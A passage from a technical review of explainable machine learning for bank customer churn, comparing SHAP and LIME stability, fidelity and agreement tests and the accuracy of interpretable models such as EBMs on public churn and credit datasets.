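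Splitting the customers into segments also removes information about inactivity, which ranks second for the whole bank but gets zero within each segment because it no longer varies there. A full explanation of a segmented model therefore has to account for both a customer's segment and her score within it, which is presumably why the paper had to extend ordinary SHAP.

Segments can also be too small or too uniform to explain. All 60 customers with four products in ChurnModelling.csv left the bank, so a model fitted only to them would give everyone the same score, and SHAP would have no differences in score to divide among the features.

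### Why agreement between studies is weak confirmation

The rankings agree fairly well within each public file but much less between datasets:

| Data | Study | Source of the ranking | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChurnModelling.csv | Tékouabou and colleagues | SHAP | Age, with balance also high |
| ChurnModelling.csv | Karim and colleagues | SHAP | Age, number of products, active membership |
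| ChurnModelling.csv | Ndabarishye and Singh | SHAP | Age, number of products, features built from other columns |
| BankChurners.csv | Peng and colleagues | SHAP | Transaction count, transaction amount, unpaid balance |
| Probably BankChurners.csv | Li and Yan | SHAP and causal inference | Transaction count and amount, number of products, quarterly changes |
| Royal Bank of Canada | Chopra and colleagues | XGBoost's importance scores | Number of outside institutions the client had sent money to |

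The three studies of ChurnModelling.csv are close to being one result because they use the same 10,000 customers. If two researchers each pick 8,000 of them at random for training, about 6,400 will be in both training sets. The studies' agreement does show that the ranking doesn't depend on one team's code or one type of model. But a peculiarity of one bank, or a rule that someone used to generate the data, would appear in all three studies and in any later study of the same file.

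Age is a leading feature only in ChurnModelling.csv. Number of products matters in both public files, but the pattern differs between them. Some measure of activity appears in all three datasets, as active membership, transaction count or, at the Royal Bank of Canada, payments to other institutions. Activity is therefore the best-supported recurring driver. It is also the least surprising, because customers who have started to leave use their bank less and its competitors more.

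### Did anyone test the explanations?

Few of these studies used LIME, and those that did also used SHAP. Murindanyi and colleagues used both, as did *Bank customer churn prediction using a reproducible and explainable machine learning framework* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2026), which applied them to a public dataset of 10,000 bank customers. SHAP is probably more popular because tree-based models usually perform best in these comparisons, and TreeSHAP is fast enough to explain the prediction for every customer and produce an overall ranking of features.

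The studies made only limited checks on their explanations. Tékouabou et al. and Peng et al. each compared the SHAP ranking with their model's built-in importance scores and found much the same leading features. This makes a computing error less likely, but both rankings describe the same model, so any fault in its training data would affect both. Neither they nor Ndabarishye and Singh report repeating the explanations with different background data or a retrained model.

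None of these three teams reports showing an explanation to bank staff, and the abstracts of the other studies mention no such test. Their claims that SHAP helps managers therefore rest on the researchers' own interpretations of the plots. Some of the researchers mistook log-odds for probabilities or active membership for card usage, so bank staff with less training could probably make similar mistakes. Gaddamwar similarly criticizes churn papers for typically presenting charts of important features without specifying how a retention specialist should turn a customer's three largest attributions into an offer.

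## When explanations change or disagree

Few of the churn studies tested their explanations, so it is unclear how far a bank can rely on them. Four separate tests help assess their reliability, and an explanation can pass one but fail another.

| Test | What it checks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Whether a new run on the same customer and model gives the same explanation | Features shared between runs, and the spread of each weight |
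| Robustness | Whether the explanation holds for a slightly different customer, or after retraining | Change in the attributions relative to their size, and variation in feature ranks |
| Agreement | Whether LIME and SHAP pick the same leading features in the same order | Overlap of the top features, and rank correlation |
| Fidelity | Whether the explanation predicts how the score moves when an input changes | Gap between predicted and actual change |

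Most of the evidence comes from models that predict loan default. Defaulters, like customers who leave, are usually a minority, and lenders use the same kinds of model as those used to predict churn.

### Running the same explanation again

LIME draws its altered copies at random and KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so both can give a slightly different explanation on each run. With fixed background data, TreeSHAP does no sampling, so it returns the same numbers every time.

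Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of stability across runs, each scored from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If each explanation lists seven features and two runs share five, that pair scores 71. The Coefficients Stability Index puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap.

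They tested the indices on 56,311 Italian loan records, about 3% of them bad payers, using a boosted-tree model with 20 features. They explained one good payer's score ten times, with seven features in each explanation. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations, but a poor choice gave explanations that varied from run to run. The borrower and the model were the same each time, so the instability came from LIME's settings.

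Both indices can be high even when explanations vary between runs. The Variables Stability Index is automatically 100 if the explanation lists every feature. LIME lists ten features by default, so this happens with ChurnModelling.csv, which has ten. The Coefficients Stability Index treats two weights as equal if their intervals overlap at all, however wide the intervals are. For example, if one run gives inactivity a weight of 0.10 and another gives it 0.20, each with a margin of 0.06, the index counts them as equal. An analyst should also record the range of each weight across runs.

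A very wide kernel can make explanations stable but miss what is particular to the customer, so stability alone is a poor target. *OptiLIME* (2020), by three of the same researchers, looks for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanations while still fitting well locally, as measured by R².

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared the repeatability of KernelSHAP and LIME on a random forest that predicts income from US census records. Patel explained the scores of 120 people three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent. But KernelSHAP used 60,000 model scores per explanation (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each), while LIME used 5,000. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so giving LIME twelve times as many samples should make it about 3.5 times steadier,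 which would remove most of the gap.

### Slightly different customers

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested robustness on churn data from the fictional phone company and on 1,000 German loans. They added about 3% random noise to each customer's numeric features, recomputed the explanation, and repeated this 20 times for each of 100 customers. Their index is 1 minus the average change in the attributions, which is weighted toward the leading features and divided by the size of the original explanation. An index of 1 means nothing changed, and 0.85 means the attributions shifted by about 15% of their size.

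| Model | Telecom churn, SHAP | Telecom churn, LIME | German loans, SHAP | German loans, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.713 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.812 | 0.894 | 0.654 |

LIME's lower figures probably reflect both its run-to-run variation and its response to the noise. Repeating LIME without noise would have separated the two.

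The published procedure adds the noise after standardising the features, so 3% noise means 3% of a customer's distance from the average. An average monthly bill therefore gets almost no noise, and the index may overstate how robust the explanations are for typical customers.

An average index can also hide unstable explanations for individual cases. On a third dataset, about employees who quit, a LightGBM model trained with SMOTE had an average index of 0.70, but the index for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89. SMOTE had a mixed effect on stability. On the telecom data, it lowered LightGBM's index from 0.879 to 0.821 but raised XGBoost's from 0.848 to 0.858.

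A changed explanation is not always a fault. If the noise pushes a customer past a cut-off that the model uses, the score changes and a correct explanation has to change too. Văduva and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their index was associated with changes in the score for random forests, but only 11% to 20% for the boosted models, whose attributions often changed when the score barely did.

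The way banks store data can also cause such changes. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, which in one version treated everyone under about 41 as 29. The model's yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it normally varies between runs. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A manager can therefore put more trust in the order of the leading features than in the exact size of an attribution.

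### Retrained models

A bank that retrains its churn model every few months will get new explanations even if its customers behave as before. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) measured how much explanations vary by chance. The researchers trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted default almost equally well, with ROC-AUC between 0.774 and 0.781.

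The researchers then ranked the 79 features by average SHAP value in each model and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.93 for the top five features, and the credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models. For six features in the middle of the rankings, it was only 0.34, and one of them ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. The researchers picked those six because their ranks varied most, so 0.34 is close to a worst case. Still, the tenth reason on a manager's list may depend on the random seed.

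Rare outcomes also make explanations less stable. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, found this for both LIME and SHAP as the share of defaulters fell in UK mortgage data, with similar results on two public credit datasets.

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended the test to four kinds of model and four public credit datasets. They resampled the training data to eight default rates from 1% to 30%. At each rate they drew 25 samples, retrained the model on each and explained the scores of the same 300 borrowers. They used two measures:

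- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's attribution across the 25 models, divided by its mean. An attribution that averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03 has a coefficient of 0.3.
- Sequential rank agreement is based on how much the ranks of the leading features vary. It is 0 when all 25 models give the same order, and it rises as they diverge.

Attributions were least stable at default rates of 1% and 3%. Many banks' monthly churn rates are probably in that range, but the experiment doesn't show whether the instability came from the low share of defaulters or from their low number. Ballegeer and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so at a 1% rate the smallest dataset had about seven defaulters for training. A bank with a million customers and 1% churn has 10,000 churners, and its explanations may be much more stable than these results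 suggest.

Ballegeer and colleagues also tested models trained to minimise each loan's expected cost. These saved money compared with ordinary models, but their explanations were less stable at every default rate. A churn model that weights each customer by balance during training could have the same problem. The Royal Bank of Canada team avoided it by using the predicted outflow only after scoring, which leaves the score and its explanation unchanged.

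In this experiment LIME's attributions generally varied less than SHAP's, the reverse of what Patel and Văduva and colleagues found, probably because retraining is a different test. LIME averages over a wide neighbourhood, which smooths out small differences between retrained models. The coefficient of variation divides by the mean, so it is very large for features whose average attribution is close to zero. Neither method is consistently more stable.

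Good predictive performance does not guarantee consistent explanations either, since the 100 models in the Taiwanese study performed almost identically but their explanations differed. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) reached the same conclusion using a set of stability measures for SHAP.

### LIME against SHAP

Analysts usually measure agreement between two explanations by counting how many of the top few features they share and comparing the order of those features. For the invented bank's example customer, LIME at its default settings ranks age first, inactivity second and holding one product third. SHAP gives the same order when all the bank's customers are used as the background data, so the two agree completely on the top three features.

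If the background contains only inactive customers, inactivity gets a SHAP value of zero and drops to third place. The two explanations then share one of their top two features, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, falls to 0.5. Neither method is wrong, because each compares the customer with a different group, which the analyst chose. Counting shared features also ignores direction, so an analyst should check that those features have the same sign in both explanations.

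Patel cites Krishna and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. Picking whichever explanation looks more plausible is risky, because it favours what the analyst already believed.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP is also limited evidence that a churn driver is genuine, because both methods describe the same model and would both rank a leaked feature highly. Gaddamwar argues that their agreement on the top drivers of telecom churn raises confidence that those drivers are genuine. But the main model in that study was a logistic regression, for which the two methods should agree almost automatically because there are no interactions to divide among the features.

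### Does the explanation predict the score?

Fidelity is the test closest to what a manager needs. An analyst changes one entry in the customer's record, scores the record again and compares the fall with the explanation's figure. For the example customer:

| Change to the record | Actual fall in score | LIME, default settings | SHAP, whole bank as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.35 | 0.265 | 0.210 |
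| Active | 0.30 | 0.215 | 0.115 |
| More than one product | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Both methods get the order right but understate the effects of age and inactivity. SHAP understates the effect of inactivity by more than half because its baseline already includes inactive customers.

LIME's R² cannot replace this test, because in Patel's experiment it stayed almost constant across the age bands while LIME's weights changed. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful. Visani and colleagues warn that repeated LIME runs may agree with one another without being close to the model.

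Another approach is to generate data in which the researcher knows which features matter and check whether the explainer finds them. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, published by the European finance research network SUERF, describes such a test for credit data. The test needs a model that has learned the right pattern, because an explainer that accurately describes a badly trained model would fail.

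### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that if a model could be any of a flexible enough class, using SHAP to infer how it responds to changes in its inputs can do no better than random guessing. The result applies to every attribution method that is, like SHAP, both linear and additive (the paper calls additivity "completeness").

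A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a third of customers hold one product, a third hold two and a third hold three, and two possible models use only this feature:

| Products held | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a customer with one product, SHAP gives +0.10 in both models, because her score of 0.40 is 0.10 above the average of 0.30. Selling her a second product would lower her score by 0.30 in model A and raise it by 0.05 in model B. The bank could not tell which model it has from the SHAP value, or from the LIME value, which is about +0.15 in both.

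Churn data do contain reversals like these. In ChurnModelling.csv, the churn rate is lower for customers with two products than for those with one, then jumps at three. Still, the theorem is about what can go wrong in a flexible class of models, and a model trained on real customers may behave more simply.

A bank can also restrict the model, for instance so that the churn score never rises as customer activity increases. This restriction guarantees the direction of the response, whether or not the bank uses SHAP.

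Perhaps the best reply is that SHAP divides a score among the inputs and was never meant to predict how the score would change if an input changed. That reply doesn't justify the many churn papers that use SHAP to recommend what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that users state exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. To see how a second product would affect a customer's score, for example, an analyst can change the number of products in that customer's record and run the model again.

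People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Văduva and colleagues note.

### Permutation importance as a cross-check

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when it loses the information in one feature. The analyst takes customers who were not in the training data, shuffles one column so that each customer gets someone else's value, and scores them again. The drop in performance is the feature's importance. Unlike LIME and SHAP, this calculation uses whether each customer actually left the bank.

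If the invented bank's scores match its customers' true chances of leaving, the Brier score is 0.165 (lower is better). Shuffling age raises it to 0.196, shuffling inactivity to 0.182 and shuffling the product feature to 0.167. This order matches the SHAP ranking.

SHAP and permutation importance can rank features very differently when a model has learned noise. Molnar and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 20 random features to predict a target unrelated to any of them. SHAP correctly gave importance to the features the model used, but their permutation importance on new data was about zero because none of them helped prediction. A churn feature with a high SHAP rank and almost no permutation importance is therefore suspect.

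Shuffling can make overlapping features look unimportant. If a model uses both the number of transactions and the amount spent, shuffling one leaves most of the same information available in the other. Shuffling also creates data for customers who could not exist, as LIME does.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Gaddamwar found that the drop in accuracy agreed with SHAP on the two strongest predictors. When few customers leave, accuracy barely changes for weaker features, so ROC-AUC or PR-AUC is a better choice.

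### A checking routine for a churn model

A bank can run four checks on a few hundred customers, including some whose scores are close to its threshold.

The analyst explains each customer ten times with different random seeds and records which features appear and how far their weights range. Computing Visani and colleagues' indices took 10 to 12 seconds per borrower on a laptop, so 400 customers would take a little over an hour. This check can reveal too few copies or a badly chosen kernel width, but not an error that recurs in every run, such as a linear model that fits poorly. TreeSHAP always passes because it doesn't use random sampling, so passing is little evidence that its explanations are sound.

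To test how the background data affects the attributions, the analyst first draws several random background samples of the same size. If the attributions differ much between them, the samples are too small. The analyst then uses a different background group, such as only customers who stayed. Differences here come from changing the comparison, and the check can't show which comparison is right. The bank has to choose one and write it down.

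To check a SHAP ranking, the analyst also ranks the features by permutation importance on held-out customers and investigates any that rank far higher in SHAP. This catches features that the model picked up by accident, but it can't test the explanation for an individual customer or the direction of a feature's effect.

The analyst retrains the model on new training samples, perhaps 25 times as Ballegeer and colleagues did, and explains the same customers each time. The analyst then counts how often each customer's leading reason stays in the top three. This identifies reasons that depend on chance in training, which the bank can leave out of what managers see.

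*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* recommends averaging importance over several models to get a steadier ranking. The average doesn't describe any single model, so a bank that reports it should also score its customers with the average of the models. For boosted trees, if every model uses the same background data, the averaged SHAP values are then the exact SHAP values of the averaged log-odds, because SHAP is linear.

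A leaked feature can pass all four checks. If card closures lowered the transaction counts in BankChurners.csv, transaction count will still rank near the top in repeated runs, with most backgrounds, in permutation importance, and after every refit on the same file.

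## Interpretable models and the accuracy they give up

A bank needs those checks because LIME and SHAP are calculated separately from the score they explain. An interpretable model can be read directly, so there is no random sampling, background data or local fit to go wrong. It can still learn from a leaked feature or change when the bank retrains it. It may also be less accurate, and on churn data the size of that loss depends heavily on the type of interpretable model. A plain logistic regression often ranks customers much worse than boosted trees do, while an additive model that fits curves to the features usually ranks them almost as well.

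### Models that a person can read

Logistic regression is the easiest to check, because it has one weight per feature. If inactivity raises a customer's probability of churning from 0.10 to 0.20, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The weight is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, which an auditor can check with a calculator. The weights become harder to read when features overlap. Karim and colleagues added seven features computed from the original ten, including balance per product and a flag for a zero balance. A customer's balance therefore enters their logistic regression through four inputs, and no single weight describes its effect.

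A shallow decision tree sorts customers using only a few questions in a row. A tree with five levels has at most 32 end groups, each defined by a rule such as "over 50, inactive, one product". Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, capped their trees at six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A shallow tree is awkward for building a call list because everyone in an end group has the same score. If the riskiest group has 1,400 customers and the bank can call 1,000, the tree can't rank the customers within that group.

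The standard algorithm for building decision trees picks one split at a time, so it can miss a better small tree. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole. Billa and colleagues found that one of these, GOSDT, built much smaller trees that performed about as well as ordinary ones, but training took roughly 100 times longer.

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

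$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$$

The sum has one curve, f_j, for each feature j, and the bank can plot each curve. A curve can rise and then fall, which a single weight can't represent. The last term is a grid of values for a pair of features, and a GAM may have a few of these grids to capture interactions. The model scores a customer by adding up one value from each curve and grid.

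### Reading the invented model without an explainer

The invented model from the first section is a GAM with one two-feature term, except that it adds probabilities instead of log-odds. The manager can see from its formula that if the example customer started using her account again, her score would fall by 0.30, because she would lose the 0.10 for inactivity and the 0.20 for being both over 50 and inactive. Neither the SHAP value nor the LIME weight for inactivity predicted that fall.

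The formula needs a convention to make its curves and grids unique. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) point out in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no prediction. Part of a single-feature curve can also be moved into a grid. They remove this ambiguity by requiring every curve to average zero over the customers and every grid to average zero along each of its features.

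With the same bank as before, where 30% of customers are over 50, half are inactive and half hold one product, the example customer's score has these two forms:

| Term | As first written | With every term averaging zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| Age over 50 | +0.15 | +0.175 |
| Inactive | +0.10 | +0.080 |
| One product | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| Over 50 and inactive | +0.20 | +0.070 |
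| Score | 0.60 | 0.600 |

Both columns describe the same model. In the second, becoming active changes the inactivity term from +0.08 to −0.08 and the joint term from +0.07 to −0.07, again a total fall of 0.30. The reader has to look up two terms to find this effect, but the result is exact.

In the second column, SHAP splits the joint term of 0.07 equally between age and inactivity. Age gets 0.21, which is its own term of 0.175 plus 0.035, and inactivity gets 0.115, which is 0.08 plus 0.035. Running SHAP on a GAM therefore gives a less detailed account than the GAM already provides.

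### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians traditionally fit GAM curves with splines, which are smooth pieces of polynomial joined together. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses small trees instead. This approach goes back to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, a large comparison of ways to fit GAMs, which found that boosting with shallow trees, averaged over random samples, worked best on data with a small or moderate number of features. The usual software is InterpretML, an open-source Python package. Training works as follows:

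1. Divide each numeric feature into many narrow ranges, and give every customer the same starting score, the log-odds of the overall churn rate.
2. Calculate each customer's error, as ordinary gradient boosting does.
3. Fit a tree with two or three end groups to the errors, using only the first feature. Add a small fraction of its output, such as a hundredth, to that feature's running total, and update the scores.
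4. Recalculate the errors and do the same with the second feature, then the third, until every feature has had a turn.
5. Repeat the cycle, often thousands of times, until the fit to held-out customers stops improving.
6. Add up all the trees for each feature. Every tree used only that feature, so the sum is a table with one value per range, which is the feature's curve.
7. Keep the curves fixed and estimate how much of the remaining error each pair of features could remove. Keep the best few pairs and learn a grid for each in the same way.
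8. Repeat the training on several random subsamples and average the results. The spread between subsamples gives error bars for the curves.

An ordinary boosted tree can split on age and then on activity, which mixes the two features so that nobody can separate their effects afterwards. The one-feature rule in step 3 prevents this.

The invented bank shows why the procedure works. To keep the arithmetic short, this example takes full-size steps on probabilities and starts every customer at 0.25. The average error is +0.175 for customers over 50 and −0.075 for younger ones, and these values become the age curve. The remaining errors average +0.08 for inactive customers and −0.08 for active ones. Once these are subtracted, the errors left average +0.025 and −0.025 for the two values of the product feature. After this one cycle, the curves match the second column of the table.

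The remaining errors are +0.07 for inactive customers over 50, −0.07 for active customers over 50, −0.03 for younger inactive customers and +0.03 for younger active customers. Only the pair of age and inactivity can remove these errors, so step 7 selects that pair and the model is complete.

This works so well because the three features are independent. If most older customers were inactive, a full-size first step would attribute much of the effect of inactivity to age, because age came first. Taking small steps on each feature in turn divides the shared effect more evenly, but the division is still partly arbitrary.

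*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) argues that the pair search can give low priority to two features that matter only in combination. This is less of a concern in churn data if the important pairs involve features such as age and activity, which also matter separately.

### The loss on the 10,000-customer file

Karim and colleagues give the clearest measure of how much accuracy a linear model loses on ChurnModelling.csv. Their logistic regression's ROC-AUC was 0.076 lower than that of their best LightGBM, and its PR-AUC was 0.18 lower. The test set had 407 leavers, which gives each ROC-AUC a margin of error of roughly ±0.02, so chance can't explain the ROC-AUC gap. The gap was slightly larger in cross-validation on the training customers, where logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.777 and LightGBM 0.865.

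Karim and colleagues' Brier scores are a less reliable measure of the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, because the logistic regression's poor score is probably mostly due to the extra weight given to leavers in training, which a bank can leave out. They also say their voting ensemble has the lowest Brier score, 0.118, but their table lists 0.106 for the random forest.

Lu and colleagues tested an additive model on the same data. They used a Gaussian process, which fits smooth curves and estimates the uncertainty around them, and limited it to the effects of single features and pairs of features. Its ROC-AUC was 0.856, against 0.853 for XGBoost, averaged over five splits with four-fifths of the customers used for training in each. The difference is smaller than the variation between splits (about 0.009), so the two models performed about equally well.

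With ten features the model could use 55 terms, but it reached its best ROC-AUC with about five. Lu and colleagues ranked the terms by how much of the variation in the model's output each one accounts for. The top five were age, active membership, country, gender and the combination of age and active membership. The age curve rises until about 55. Older customers are more likely to leave if they are inactive, but more likely to stay if they are active. A logistic regression with one weight for age can't represent either pattern.

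Oddly, those five terms don't include the number of products. Karim and colleagues' SHAP ranking put it second, and its relationship with churn, the "product paradox", is the least linear in the file. A logistic regression on this feature alone would give it a negative weight, because customers who left hold slightly fewer products on average. It would therefore rank customers with four products as the least likely to leave, although all of them left. Based on the counts in the file, that ranking has a ROC-AUC of 0.58. A curve puts the four product groups in the right order and reaches 0.71. Because one feature can make this much difference, "about five terms" is better taken as evidence that a few terms are enough than as evidence that these five are the right ones.

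The results of Karim and colleagues and Lu and colleagues come from different splits, so the gap between 0.856 and 0.867 does not show that the additive model loses 0.011. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning models on 51 tables, gives a fairer comparison because it tests every model on the same splits. It includes Bank_Customer_Churn, a Kaggle copy with 10,000 rows and ten features that is almost certainly ChurnModelling.csv. *TabArena* tuned each model with up to 200 combinations of settings. The EBM reached 0.864, XGBoost and LightGBM 0.866, and CatBoost 0.870, while the linear model reached only 0.773.

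Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are newer neural networks that developers train in advance on a very large number of tables. When they score a new customer, they take data on the bank's past customers as part of the input. *RAD-TFM* (2026), which adapts such models to particular fields, and *Localized TabICLv2* (2026), which adapts one to larger tables, also report results for the Bank_Customer_Churn file.

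| Study | Linear or logistic | Additive with pairs | Boosted trees | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | 0.791 | – | LightGBM 0.867 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | – | Gaussian process 0.856 | XGBoost 0.853 | – |
| *TabArena* | 0.773 | EBM 0.864 | XGBoost 0.866, CatBoost 0.870 | TabPFNv2 0.874 |
| *RAD-TFM* | 0.745 | – | XGBoost 0.845, CatBoost 0.878 | TabPFNv2 0.875 |
| *Localized TabICLv2* | – | – | XGBoost 0.843 | TabICLv2 0.871 |

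XGBoost scores from 0.843 to 0.866 on the same file in these studies. That range of 0.023 is more than ten times the gap between the EBM and XGBoost in *TabArena*. A bank that carefully tuned one of the two models and left the other at its default settings could easily mistake whichever model it tuned for the better one.

No model in the table exceeds 0.88, so the ten features probably don't contain much more information about who left. The EBM is about 0.01 below the best model in the table, and the linear models are 0.08 to 0.13 below the best model in the same study.

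### Leavers found per 1,000 calls

A ROC-AUC gap means little to a retention team with a fixed number of calls. In Karim and colleagues' test set, at a threshold of 0.50, logistic regression flagged about 732 customers, of whom 296 left, which is equivalent to 404 leavers per 1,000 calls. LightGBM flagged 607 customers, with 509 leavers per 1,000 calls. The two lists differ in length, though, and a longer list usually has a lower share of leavers.

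To compare lists of the same length, one can estimate the number of leavers in each from the ROC-AUC alone, assuming that the scores of leavers and stayers follow bell curves of equal width. This assumption is rough but works reasonably well here. For the 413 customers whom Karim and colleagues' LightGBM model flagged at a threshold of 0.62, the estimate was that 61% would leave, and 64% did.

The table applies this estimate to the *TabArena* scores for two banks that can each make 1,000 calls. The first has 5,000 customers and the same churn rate as ChurnModelling.csv, so about 1,020 will leave. The second has 50,000 customers, of whom 2%, or 1,000, will leave.

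| Model | ROC-AUC | Leavers found, 20% churn | Leavers found, 2% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling at random | 0.500 | 204 | 20 |
| Linear model | 0.773 | 482 | 147 |
| EBM | 0.864 | 612 | 268 |
| XGBoost | 0.866 | 616 | 272 |
| CatBoost | 0.870 | 622 | 279 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.874 | 629 | 287 |

The EBM would find about four fewer leavers per 1,000 calls than XGBoost at either bank, and 17 to 19 fewer than the best model. The linear model would find about 130 fewer leavers than the EBM at the first bank, and little more than half as many as the EBM at the second.

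Many of the leavers counted here would leave even if the bank called them. If an offer persuades one leaver in ten to stay, the four extra leavers that XGBoost finds per 1,000 calls mean only 0.4 more customers kept. A bank could reasonably give up that gain for a model its auditors can read.

### Whether the result holds on other data

The EBM's loss is sometimes larger on telecom data. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* compares models on five datasets, two of them fictional, and estimates the profit per customer from a retention campaign. The table compares logistic regression and the EBM with TabPFN-3.5, the strongest foundation model shown, and numbers the datasets in the paper's order.

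| Dataset | Logistic regression, ROC-AUC | EBM, ROC-AUC | TabPFN-3.5, ROC-AUC | Profit lost with logistic regression | Profit lost with EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.682 | 0.702 | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 37.8% | 18.8% |

The EBM's ROC-AUC is 0.020 below TabPFN-3.5's on both the third and fifth datasets, but its campaign profit is 2.5% lower on the third and 18.8% lower on the fifth. Campaign profit depends mostly on the customers ranked most likely to churn, and on the fifth dataset the EBM's PR-AUC was 0.194, compared with 0.238 for TabPFN-3.5. On the first dataset, logistic regression would earn slightly more than the EBM, so the EBM's curves don't always help.

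*TabArena* has results for other business tables, and they vary as much:

| Table | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment trouble (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Responses to a marketing campaign | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| Fitness-club customers | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.815 |
| Employees changing jobs | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Employee access requests at Amazon | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |

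The loan table, with 150,000 borrowers, is the closest to bank data, and there the EBM loses 0.002. Every column in the Amazon table is categorical. CatBoost has special handling for such columns, which probably explains much of its lead, since LightGBM reached only 0.850.

Over all 51 datasets in *TabArena*, the EBM did worse than its result on the bank file would suggest. Its average rank after tuning was 23.3, against 13.1 for LightGBM and 36.6 for the linear model, where lower is better. The best model on each dataset had on average 15% lower error than the EBM, 9% lower than LightGBM and 31% lower than the linear model. Kübler's (2021) tutorial, *The Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes the method as "As accurate as gradient boosting, as interpretable as linear regression." The accuracy claim is about right for ChurnModelling.csv but too generous for the full benchmark.

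Krishnamoorthy's results are more favourable to the EBM. On 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost. *TabArena* also includes tables with numeric outcomes or several classes, and it measures error relative to the best model, which makes small differences between highly accurate models look larger. The yes-or-no datasets are the better guide for a churn model because churn is also a yes-or-no outcome.

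Krishnamoorthy also counted the separate parts a reviewer would have to inspect in each model. The EBM had 2,278 on average, counting each range of each curve and each cell of each grid as one part. XGBoost had 1,674 end groups and LightGBM 3,051. Krishnamoorthy treats the count as a rough proxy, and it overstates how hard an EBM is to read, since a person looks at a curve as a whole and not at hundreds of separate values. The count still shows that an EBM is not a small model.

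Models with roughly 130 to 140 parts, including Krishnamoorthy's method and the older RuleFit, had mean ROC-AUCs between 0.898 and 0.900. On those datasets, moving from boosted trees to an EBM lowered ROC-AUC by about 0.001, and moving from an EBM to a model short enough to check line by line lowered it by a further 0.008 to 0.010.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This agrees with the results so far if "strict" means that some interpretable model is often about as good as the best black box. A bank can still lose performance by choosing the wrong interpretable model, as the linear results on ChurnModelling.csv show.

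The study by Billa and colleagues is the largest, with 216 datasets, of which 79 had yes-or-no outcomes. It compares only interpretable models, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by not using a black box. Among the seven models it tested on yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight lead, Naive Bayes was clearly worst and the others' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues could not predict which model would do best from a dataset's size, class balance and similar properties. The only clear pattern they found was that logistic regression did relatively better when a single feature separated the two outcomes well.

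The comparison used F1, which depends on a threshold and can hide differences in ranking, although the results were similar with the Brier score. A bank has little choice but to try several models on its own customers.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

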